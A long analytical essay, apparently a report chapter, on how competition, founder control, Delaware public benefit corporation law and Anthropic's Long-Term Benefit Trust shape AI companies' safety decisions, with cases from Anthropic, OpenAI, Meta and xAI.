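Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

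A variation on the race model gives this argument some support. Suppose a company with no enmity, which wants only to avoid a disaster, faces a rival that will stay at a safety level of 0.2 whatever the company does. With *µ* = 1, complete safety would give the careful company a 2% chance of winning and leave the chance of disaster at about 78%. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.53, which lowers the chance of disaster to about 73%. So even a selfless company should give up some safety to stay in the race. But the benefit is small, and it disappears if the rival would have become more careful in response to a good example.

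Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides rivalry. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of the old policy's danger levels, and that a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, adds that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a level requiring a costly pause. Investors hoping for a share offering would also have welcomed more freedom to release models, so the new text does not prove that rivals caused the change.

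The case is still useful for judging governance. Anthropic's rules required its board, which outside investors did not control, to approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees' position on the change is not public, but their involvement did not preserve the old promise.

Anthropic announced the change openly, but the old promise may have misled people. The promise's exception for careless rivals was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that many readers thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The first policy, from 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic widened it the next year. The footnote was public, though, and there is no evidence that managers meant to break the promise when they made it.

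Williams and Freund came to see the new policy as better than a promise Anthropic would probably not have kept, partly because the company must now publish regular reports on the overall risk of its models. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic had given $20 million that month to a group that supports such rules, which makes its explanation more believable. Williams and Freund still thought its efforts fell short of what its argument required.

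The remaining promises are narrow. The promise to match careful rivals applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful. If there are three, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all of them are is about 51%. The promise to delay when Anthropic is well ahead fits the race model, in which a leader who knows everyone's capability takes more precautions the bigger its lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this is a statement of intent that nobody could show Anthropic had broken.

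### Permission to match a careless rival

OpenAI had written a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the exception. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under it.

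The conditions are better than nothing, and the most important is the duty to announce an adjustment, because loosening safeguards in secret would be misconduct. But a company only slightly more careful than its most careless rival could still be very careless. The test of overall risk is weak for the same reason that Hart and Zingales's shareholder sells to the polluter. Once one dangerous system is available, each further company can argue that its release changes little, and if they all argue this, nobody is responsible for the result. Anthropic has tried to guard against this by requiring its board and the Trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on such an argument.

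Permission to match a rival can also discourage the rival from cutting corners, because the rival knows its advantage would not last. Askell and colleagues note that the threat of retaliation helps cooperation when the same players meet repeatedly. Retaliation in a price war gives customers lower prices, but in a safety race it exposes the public to more risk.

These exceptions also weaken California's SB 53, because a company that loosens its safeguards in ways its own framework allows has probably not violated that framework.

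### When rivals do not prevent restraint

Competition sometimes rewards caution. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with starting a "race to the top", because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Eleven other companies have now done so, according to Williams and Freund, though governments were also asking for frameworks, and publishing one costs much less than delaying a release. Some rivals also built filters to block help with biological weapons, like those Anthropic introduced in May 2025. This is better evidence, because filters cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate customers.

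Safety can also be a selling point with customers who worry about leaks or errors. But few of them could tell whether a developer had properly run the tests that protect third parties.

The clearest recent example of restraint is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales, four times the delay in the testing example.

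How much this cost Anthropic depends on whether a rival could have sold customers a comparable model in the meantime. The episode shows that a company under commercial pressure can hold back a dangerous product, but it is weaker evidence that the company would do so if a rival were only a week behind.

### Rivalry reaches a company through everyone it depends on

Rivals put pressure on a company because investors can fund them instead, customers can buy from them and staff can join them. When the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement the same day. A company whose board investors cannot remove still faces this pressure, and firms with fewer safeguards may take whatever business it gives up.

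Shareholders who own several competitors feel this pressure least. In the testing example, a fund with 1% of one company loses $400,000 if that company delays alone. If the fund also owns 1% of the rival, it gets back $300,000 from the sales that move there, so the delay costs it only $100,000. An employee whose savings are all in the first company's shares gets nothing back, and neither does a founder with a large stake in that company and none in its rivals. Rivalry should therefore make employees and founders more impatient than a diversified fund, which is a reason to doubt that removing outside shareholders' votes removes the pressure to hurry.

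Competition can also push companies toward safety. A company with a reputation for carelessness may lose staff to a more careful rival, as OpenAI lost Jan Leike to Anthropic. This pressure depends on at least one competitor being visibly more careful, and it weakens if that competitor loosens its own rules to keep up.

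## Does control by founders reduce misconduct?

Founders who control their companies still face pressure from rivals, but they can outvote other shareholders. If pressure from those shareholders is the main cause of misconduct, founder-controlled companies such as Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX should behave better than companies whose shareholders can replace the board.

### How a tenth of the shares becomes a majority

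Founders usually keep control through dual-class shares, which give some owners many more votes per share than others. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns ten, with ten votes each, and the public owns 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, which is enough to choose the directors.

A founder who owns a share *a* of such a company has a majority of the votes when 10*a* is greater than 1 − *a*, so he needs just over one share in eleven, or 9.1%. The other shareholders would then bear almost 91% of the company's losses and could not outvote him.

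| Company | Founders' votes in 2026 | Founders' share of the company | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 60.8% in April | about 13.5% | Ten votes for each founder share |
| Alphabet | Larry Page 27.4%, Sergey Brin 25.3% | about 6% together | A third class of shares has no votes |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, 82.4% after its public offering | less than half | Founder shares also elect 51% of directors |

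The figures for Meta come from the statement it sent shareholders before its annual meeting (Meta, 2026). Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that neither founder alone has a majority of the votes. Alphabet also asked shareholders to set aside another 200 million non-voting shares for staff pay, which would not dilute the founders' votes.

SpaceX has gone furthest in protecting its founder's control. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), filed before the company went public in June, gives holders of the ten-vote shares the right to elect 51% of the directors for as long as one such share exists. In principle, the holder of a single ten-vote share could choose most of the board of a company worth almost $1.8 trillion. Only holders of these shares can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive, and he owns most of them. Fortune (2026) reports that pension funds objected that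 nobody could fire Musk unless he voted against himself.

SpaceX also uses Texas law to limit what other shareholders can do. They need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to sue directors on the company's behalf or to put most proposals to a vote. The investors who asked Meta to study tying executives' pay to child safety held $800 million of its stock, so they would have needed 66 times as much at SpaceX. SpaceX's bylaws rule out class actions and jury trials in disputes with shareholders.

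### What stock exchanges excuse

American stock exchanges require less of a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq does not require such a company to have a majority of independent directors, or fully independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. The independent directors must still meet without managers present, according to *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a guide by the law firm Weil.

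SpaceX intends to use some of these exemptions. Meta could use them too, but chooses to have a board on which everyone except Zuckerberg is independent under Nasdaq's rules. These directors still depend on Zuckerberg's votes for their seats. John Elkann, a director, kept his seat even though the count in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) implies that about 56% of the outside votes went against him, if all the ten-vote shares supported him.

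### Why a founder might be more careful, or less

Alphabet's board credits its share structure with "long-term stability and growth", and Meta's says its structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. This defence has some merit, because a hired chief executive who misses a profit forecast may lose his job, while a controlling founder will not. If pressure to meet forecasts causes some workplace injuries, as Caskey and Ozel's study suggests, a founder has less reason to give in to it.

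Control also makes it harder to avoid responsibility. In the testing example, shareholders who each accept blame in proportion to their stake would approve the two-week delay only if they valued a dollar of harm to others at more than 44 cents. A founder with a tenth of the shares would lose $4 million, a tenth of the company's net cost. If he accepted blame for all the harm because he alone made the decision, he would approve the delay at any value above about 4.4 cents. A controlling founder who takes full responsibility would therefore need much less concern for others than small shareholders would to choose the delay.

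A controlling founder can also be more reckless. Suppose he owns 10% of the company and wants to release a risky feature to embarrass a rival, and lawsuits and lost customers will cost the company $40 million more than the feature earns. He loses $4 million and the other shareholders lose $36 million. In general, he will pursue a personal aim when it is worth more to him than *aL*, where *a* is his share of the company and *L* is the company's loss. A hired chief executive with a small stake has the same temptation, but his board can dismiss him.

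The scorecards described earlier show no advantage for founder control. The three founder-controlled companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, earned very different grades, and Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, scored between Google and Meta on the White House commitments. Three companies are too few to separate the effect of founder control from that of other differences between companies.

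### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and that such conversations should never have been allowed.

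Meta's staff had put in writing that its chatbots could flirt with children, which makes the case much closer to knowingly exposing others to serious risk than to a mistake such as testers missing a flaw. The board had the usual safeguards, including a committee of independent directors that it made responsible in June 2025 for overseeing generative AI and the well-being of young users. The rules were still in force two months later, when Meta changed them in response to a news agency's questions.

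Shareholders had no vote on the rules, and there is no sign that they had asked for them. But their votes the following May don't suggest that they would have been much stricter than Zuckerberg. The table shows support for three proposals among the outside votes cast for or against, assuming that all the ten-vote shares opposed them.

| Proposal at Meta's May 2026 meeting | Support among outside votes |
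|---|---|
| One vote for every share | about 85% |
| Assess how generative AI chatbots affect data protection | about 21% |
| Study tying executives' pay to child safety | about 11% |

The 85% is higher than the 68% given earlier because it leaves out outside investors who did not vote. A large majority of outside investors wanted the power to overrule Zuckerberg, but most of those who voted sided with him on the two proposals closest to the chatbot problem. Some may have cared about children but disliked the proposed remedies.

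Before the vote, ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that campaigns on social issues, warned Meta's investors that the company faced more than 2,000 pending cases over child safety and that a second phase of the New Mexico trial had begun in front of a judge. These cases mainly concern Meta's social networks, so they are not evidence about the chatbot rules.

Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of Meta's shares, but the other shareholders could not outvote him. If Meta pays the full $18 billion it agreed to in August 2026 over children's safety, he will bear about $2.4 billion of the cost and they will bear the other $15.6 billion. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal, blames his control for a list of failings that includes harm to children's mental health. The list shows that he was in charge, but not that a board answerable to other shareholders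 would have done better.

### Grok's images

In late 2025 and early 2026, sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot Grok spread across X, Musk's social network. Some showed nearly naked women and children. xAI said in January that it had added measures to block such requests, and Ireland's data protection regulator opened an investigation in February, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

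SpaceX took over xAI that month and later had to describe these events to investors. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an automatically generated summary, reports that SpaceX linked the images to Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which had weaker safety filters. Someone at xAI chose to offer those modes. Whether that choice was misconduct depends on whether and when managers knew that the modes would produce sexual images of real people and children.

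According to the same summary, SpaceX reserved more than $500 million for possible legal losses. By August the company had reported more than $350 million in probable losses (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). The August figure also covers patent and privacy disputes, so it doesn't show how much Grok's images cost the company.

xAI had no public shareholders to push it into this, but it was under commercial pressure. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that when xAI joined SpaceX, it had billions of dollars of debt, little revenue and well-funded rivals. Offering a chatbot that does what competitors' chatbots refuse to do is one way to stand out. SpaceX's plan to sell shares to the public did help afterwards, in a sense, because it required the company to disclose the risks.

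### The end of xAI's public purpose

xAI had once made a legal commitment to the public. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to a PBC, and it had dropped that status by May 2024. The broadcaster CNBC reported the change in August 2025, and xAI does not appear to have announced it. At the time of the change, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

Later in May 2024, xAI announced $6 billion of new investment. Its investors may have wanted a conventional company, as OpenAI's did, but no public evidence shows that they asked for one. Musk may also have had his own reasons for wanting one. Either way, his control did not preserve xAI's benefit status. Anthropic's founders, who hold just over half of the company's votes, have so far kept its benefit status.

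### What studies of dual-class companies measure

Most research on dual-class shares is about whether they are good for investors. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found that American dual-class companies were worth more when insiders owned a larger stake, and less when insiders held more of the votes. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that chief executives earned more and companies made worse acquisitions when the gap between insiders' votes and their stake was wider. Both results fit the earlier calculation, in which a founder bears only part of the financial cost of getting his way.

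These studies are weaker evidence about misconduct. A founder who wasted money on a vanity project and one who gave up profits to protect the public would both lower the share price, so a low price cannot show which kind of founder a company has. Founders also choose whether to use dual-class shares, and those who do may run different kinds of businesses from those who don't.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other investors with about $5.2 trillion, wants a time limit on founders' extra votes. Its letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), asks for the extra votes to end within seven years of a public offering unless each class of shareholders votes to keep them. The council accepts that founder-led companies can create substantial value. Under its rule, Zuckerberg would have had to ask Meta's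 other shareholders to renew his extra votes by 2019, well before the company had any chatbot rules.

SpaceX set no time limit on its ten-vote shares' extra votes. The shares normally lose those votes when an owner sells them, but some transfers within a family are exempt. Musk's relatives could therefore inherit his power, even though the best argument for founder control depends on the judgement of a particular founder.

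### What takes the place of shareholder pressure

A founder who does not have to please other shareholders still has his own aims. SpaceX's charter lets Musk compete with the company and take some business opportunities elsewhere. His other interests have already hurt SpaceX. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the local assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, over alleged offences by Musk's social network X, which SpaceX did not own at the time.

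Founders also want their companies to grow, and they can make other people pay for it. Zuckerberg can commit Meta to spending up to $145 billion in a year, mostly other shareholders' money, without fear of losing a shareholder vote. Musk moved xAI's debts and lawsuits into SpaceX, whose other owners now share them.

Founder control does not protect against the pressure of rivalry either, and may increase it. A founder who has spent years building one company probably minds a competitor's victory far more than a diversified shareholder does, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams that mind losing more take fewer safety precautions.

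## What must a public benefit corporation do by law?

A controlling founder protects a company's mission only for as long as he wants to. xAI, for example, lost its benefit status while Musk controlled it. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), the mission is part of the directors' legal duty, whoever the directors are. Delaware, where OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both incorporated, created this type of corporation in 2013. The rules, in sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law, are short and leave directors a great deal of freedom.

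### The benefit and the balance

Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. The benefit can be almost any good effect on people other than the shareholders. The food company Vital Farms lists "bringing ethically produced food to the table", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *PBCs and the Pursuit of Corporate Good* (2022). A company can largely meet a commitment like this by selling the products it would have sold anyway.

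Anthropic's stated public benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity" (CNA, *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*). A court would struggle to apply the word "responsibly". Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the meaning of socially responsible AI "just really contestable" (HeadTopics, *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*).

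Section 365 sets no weights for the three interests that directors must balance: shareholders' returns, the people affected and the stated benefit. In the testing example, a board would release the model at once if it counted a dollar of harm to others as 30 cents, but would wait if it counted that dollar as 50 cents, and the law allows either decision.

### Reports and lawsuits

At least every two years, a PBC must report to its shareholders on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards and assesses the results. The law does not require the company to have the report independently audited or to publish it, though a charter can require both. OpenAI's commercial company became a PBC in October 2025, so its first report should be due by October 2027.

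The report may still be the law's most useful protection against misconduct. It must include "objective factual information", and it is much easier to prove that a stated fact is false than that directors balanced competing interests badly. Directors who knowingly included a false fact would be deceiving investors.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) gives the example of a company whose charter promises to support a particular city's economy. If the company breaks the promise, the city cannot sue. Users and employees who own no shares cannot sue either, although a user injured by a product can still sue for the injury.

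The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, at least $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* notes that ordinary suits on a company's behalf have no such minimum. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million rule makes it far easier to sue. OpenAI is not yet listed, and 2% of its May 2026 value was about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own more than that, but most other shareholders would have to join with others to sue. A public offering would therefore let many more people sue to enforce OpenAI's mission.

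This is an odd arrangement for companies that feared their shareholders. The law requires directors to consider everyone the company affects, but leaves enforcement to shareholders, who usually gain when directors neglect this duty.

### How a company leaves the form

Delaware at first required the holders of 90% of a company's shares to approve its becoming a PBC. It lowered the threshold to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020. A PBC can become an ordinary corporation if its board and the holders of a majority of its shares agree to amend the charter, though the charter can require a larger majority. At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, which would probably decide such a vote. No vote is needed for a company to stay a PBC but stop pursuing the benefit.

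### The first court ruling

For thirteen years, no court ruled directly on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). The online marketplace Etsy gave legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a public benefit corporation in 2017.

The first ruling concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and ran short of cash in early 2025. Two funds that had already lent it money offered more in exchange for the right to turn nearly $109 million of its debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in 2021. Their stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of three directors with no interest in the deal approved it. Shareholders with more than half the stock had objected and asked for a vote.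 The company never held one, and some of those shareholders sued.

Nathan Cook, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed the case in July 2026. Cook's *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026) holds that directors of a PBC who sell control of it have no duty to get the best price. It also explains that, under section 365, directors have met their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook took this last condition to rule out only waste, where a company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave".

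The shareholders argued that nothing in the record showed the committee had balanced any interests. Cook answered that they had to allege facts to support this claim, and that their complaint was only about price. They could also have asked to inspect the company's records before suing, but did not.

Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. This is sound legal advice, but such minutes would prove that the directors discussed the public without proving that the public's interests affected the decision.

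### A release against the safety staff's advice

Suppose the safety staff of a listed PBC advise its directors to delay a model for two more weeks of tests. The directors read the advice and release the model at once. A safety researcher who owns $2 million of shares could sue them, but she would almost certainly lose. The directors were informed, because they read the advice. Under the PBC law, owning shares does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest, and the release isn't waste, because it earns money.

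She would have a better case if the chief executive had kept the advice from the board and the directors had never asked for it, because they might then not have been informed about the danger to others. Cook left open how careful directors must be in informing themselves. If the usual business judgment rule applies, she would have to show something close to recklessness.

Even a strong case might achieve little. Charters commonly protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and the PBC law extends this protection to a failure to balance the required interests, unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. The harm would fall mostly on outsiders, so the company might have no large loss to recover. A court order to stop the release would probably come too late. MPower's shareholders sued on 6 August 2025, and the court took 15 days just to decide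 not to speed up their case.

In an ordinary corporation, a shareholder with a single share could bring the suit, but she would have to argue that the early release was bad for shareholders, even though it was expected to save the company $40 million. The business judgment rule would protect the directors from that argument too. PBC law lets a shareholder argue that harm to outsiders matters for its own sake, but she is hardly more likely to win.

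| | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' aim | Long-term value for shareholders | A balance of three interests |
| Who can sue over it | Any shareholder | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in a listed company if that is less |
| Releasing the model early | Very probably protected | Very probably protected |
| Delaying it for tests | Protected if the board can link the delay to long-term value | Protected even if shareholders lose money |
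| Selling to a careful buyer for less than a careless one offers | Generally a breach of duty | Allowed |

A shareholder of either kind of company would have a stronger case if they could show that the release was illegal. The business judgment rule protects "all lawful actions" of a board, according to a Delaware ruling that Dammann quotes. Directors who knew that skipping a promised test could violate SB 53 would have a much weaker defense, so a clear promise in a safety framework may restrain a board more than the PBC law does.

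### Turning down profit or a buyer

Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, says in the HeadTopics article that the PBC form lets sincere companies pursue a mission without fear of a lawsuit. For everyday decisions, the business judgment rule already removes most of this fear. Directors who delayed a model could say that safety protects the company's reputation, and Dammann cites a scholar who thinks even an empty statement about shareholder value would protect them. The PBC's advantage is that directors can be honest about their reasons. When OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model over security concerns in September 2026, as CNA reports, its directors would not have needed to pretend that the decision was good for the share price.

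PBC status makes the most difference when a company is for sale. An ordinary board that decides to sell control must seek the best price, but a PBC's board can prefer a lower bidder who would run the company more responsibly. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have weighed Musk's suitability as an owner against his price. The board of an AI company that is a PBC could likewise choose a careful rival over a reckless one that offered more. Cook suggested that courts might still check whether the directors had balanced the interests reasonably in such a sale.

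Nobody can now buy OpenAI or Anthropic without the consent of those who control them, so this protection may matter more when control changes. Anthropic's filing describes a scenario in which someone not bound by its mission acquires the special shares that elect most of its directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. But the new holder would choose most of them, and only shareholders could sue them.

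The law permits directors of a public benefit corporation to balance public interests with shareholders' returns, but its main weakness is that it does not make them accountable to anyone but shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges this and gives it as the reason Anthropic added a trust.

### Does OpenAI use the form backwards?

Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) law protects directors who put profit first as well as those who give up profit for a public purpose. Goldblatt argues in his LexBlog abstract that this makes the form a poor fit for OpenAI. Delaware designed the form for businesses that add a public purpose. Directors of those businesses start with a duty to shareholders, and the law protects them when they depart from it for the public's sake. OpenAI started with a mission. Its 2015 charter stated that it was "not organized for the private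 gain of any person", as The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* recounts. Directors with a duty to a mission need no protection when they follow it, so at OpenAI the PBC law protects directors when they depart from the mission for profit.

Goldblatt also argues that protection from damages covers the decisions a mission-led company most needs to police, and that there is no benchmark for judging whether directors have struck the right balance between a legitimate profit motive and a mission as broad as benefiting humanity.

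The argument is weakest on safety. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, so the ordinary balancing of interests should not apply to the two-week delay. It would apply to commercial decisions, such as advertising in ChatGPT or features that keep people using it. Not For Private Gain objected in 2025 that directors of the planned PBC would have no primary duty to the mission, and that still seems to be true outside safety and security.

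Delaware lets a company's charter treat a failure to balance the required interests as bad faith. This would remove the directors' protection from damages, but few people would want to be directors on those terms.

Fried and Reiter worry about investors in the same company, because PBC duties do not constrain the OpenAI Foundation, which can subordinate profits to the mission. Both views can be right, since the law permits a board to favor either investors or the mission. Who chooses the directors therefore matters more than the directors' legal duty.

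### What listed companies have done with the form

Dammann examined the charters of all 19 PBCs that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023, leaving out shell companies formed only to buy another business. He compared them with 340 ordinary companies of similar size and age. Only four of the 19 required more than a simple majority vote to give up PBC status. Thirteen of the other 15 had such a requirement for changing other parts of their charters, so their lawyers knew how to write one. None of the 19 made it easier for shareholders to sue over the mission. The PBCs' boards and their ratings on environmental and social questions were much like those of ordinary companies.

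Dammann is more hopeful than these results suggest. He counts 16 of the 19 as showing at least one meaningful sign of commitment, because he includes dual-class shares, which nine had, and certification by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental record. But dual-class shares protect the founder's goals, whatever they are, and certification covers only past conduct. He also found that companies whose law firms were more experienced wrote stronger commitments, and concludes that legislators should wait while practice develops. His study measures what charters promise, so it cannot show whether PBCs commit less misconduct.

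Investors do not seem to see public benefit corporation (PBC) status as a threat. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became a PBC in 2021 with its shareholders' approval. Lemonade, an insurer that makes charitable giving part of its product, and the glasses company Warby Parker are also publicly traded PBCs. None of the three has a mission that would obviously require it to hold back its main product, as an AI company's mission might.

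No court appears to have ordered a PBC to pursue its stated benefit, or to have made directors pay damages for neglecting it. Fewer than two dozen PBCs are listed and suing is hard, so the lack of such rulings does not show that companies have kept their promises. MPower's shareholders, who brought the first case, were trying to protect the value of their shares.

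## Can guardians who do not answer to investors protect a mission?

Only shareholders can enforce the duties of a public benefit corporation, so Anthropic gave people who own none of its shares the power to choose most of its directors. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School call such people mission guardians. Investors do not appoint these guardians, who may override investors to protect the company's mission. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission can conflict sharply with profit: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

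### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal. That price valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. Public investors bought one of five classes of shares, according to NDTV Profit.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
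|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in all | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

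Public investors cannot outvote the trust on its four directors or the founders on the other three. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them decide how to cast the 50.1%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The other founders' stakes are almost the same size.

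The trust's four seats are less secure than they appear in the table, because one of the four directors it chooses also needs the approval of a committee that the founders will probably control. KSL reports that Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies has already allowed Anthropic to put a founder, its president Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

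The founders' share will disappear once most of them have left. The board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at one meeting. The trust would then have far more influence, because no founder bloc would choose the other directors.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's duty to the public could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. There was little sign of this in November, when the price came out above Anthropic's $70 to $78 range. Nobody can know what the shares would have sold for without the trust, but it did not keep investors away.

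### How the trustees get their seats

Anthropic chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then, the trustees have chosen new ones for one-year terms, after consulting the company. No trustee has a financial stake in Anthropic. By January 2026 there were three trustees, and only Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, remained from the original five. The other two, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine, came from foreign-policy think tanks. The original five also included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.

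Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The agreement gives no such right to users or the wider public. The trust is not a charity, so the attorneys general who bargained with OpenAI would probably have no similar power over it.

The OpenAI Foundation has to put its mission first, but Anthropic's trustees, like the company's directors, may weigh the mission, profit and other people's interests as they like. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees never have to ignore investors and could always put them first. The trustees also have fewer powers. The Foundation can veto certain major transactions, while before the listing the trust was entitled only to five days' notice of them.

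### Did the kill switch survive?

Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and so could presumably dismiss the trustees and the directors they had elected. Fried and Reiter call this power a kill switch. The trust's legal advisers, whom they quote, described it as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" and wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not disclosed the size of the required supermajority.

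During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, Time reports. Investors who could dismiss the guardians had good reason to believe him, but that power also made the guardians less able to protect the mission.

How much weaker depends on what the guardians want to do. The two-week testing delay in the earlier example costs a company a net $40 million, which is less than 0.003% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value. Stockholders would hardly organize a supermajority vote over that. A long pause that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost them $150 billion, and some would certainly try to organize one. Fried and Reiter expect investors to hold back when humanity really is in danger, partly for fear of public criticism. That assumes investors would agree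 that the danger was real, which is probably what they and the guardians would be disputing.

Some power to overrule the trust seems to have survived the listing, but different people now hold it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Press accounts of the listing do not appear to report what vote this requires or whether outside investors still have a say. If stockholders vote on this as they do on general matters, outside investors could not end the trust alone, because holders of 49.9% of the votes cannot form a supermajority.

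This would change the purpose of the kill switch. Fried and Reiter praised it as a way for investors to restrain guardians who harm them. Under the new terms, the power to remove the guardians belongs to the managers and staff they are supposed to oversee. Trustees who wanted to replace Amodei would know that he and his co-founders could respond by trying to end the trust.

Employees' votes over the trust come from Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged most of her shares has less reason than her colleagues to fear an expensive safety measure, so giving such employees more votes partly answers the worry about superstakeholders.

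### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it with progressive social aims. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 it agreed to sell itself to Unilever. Under the deal, Unilever accepted an eleven-seat board at its new subsidiary, with nine seats held by independent directors who chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

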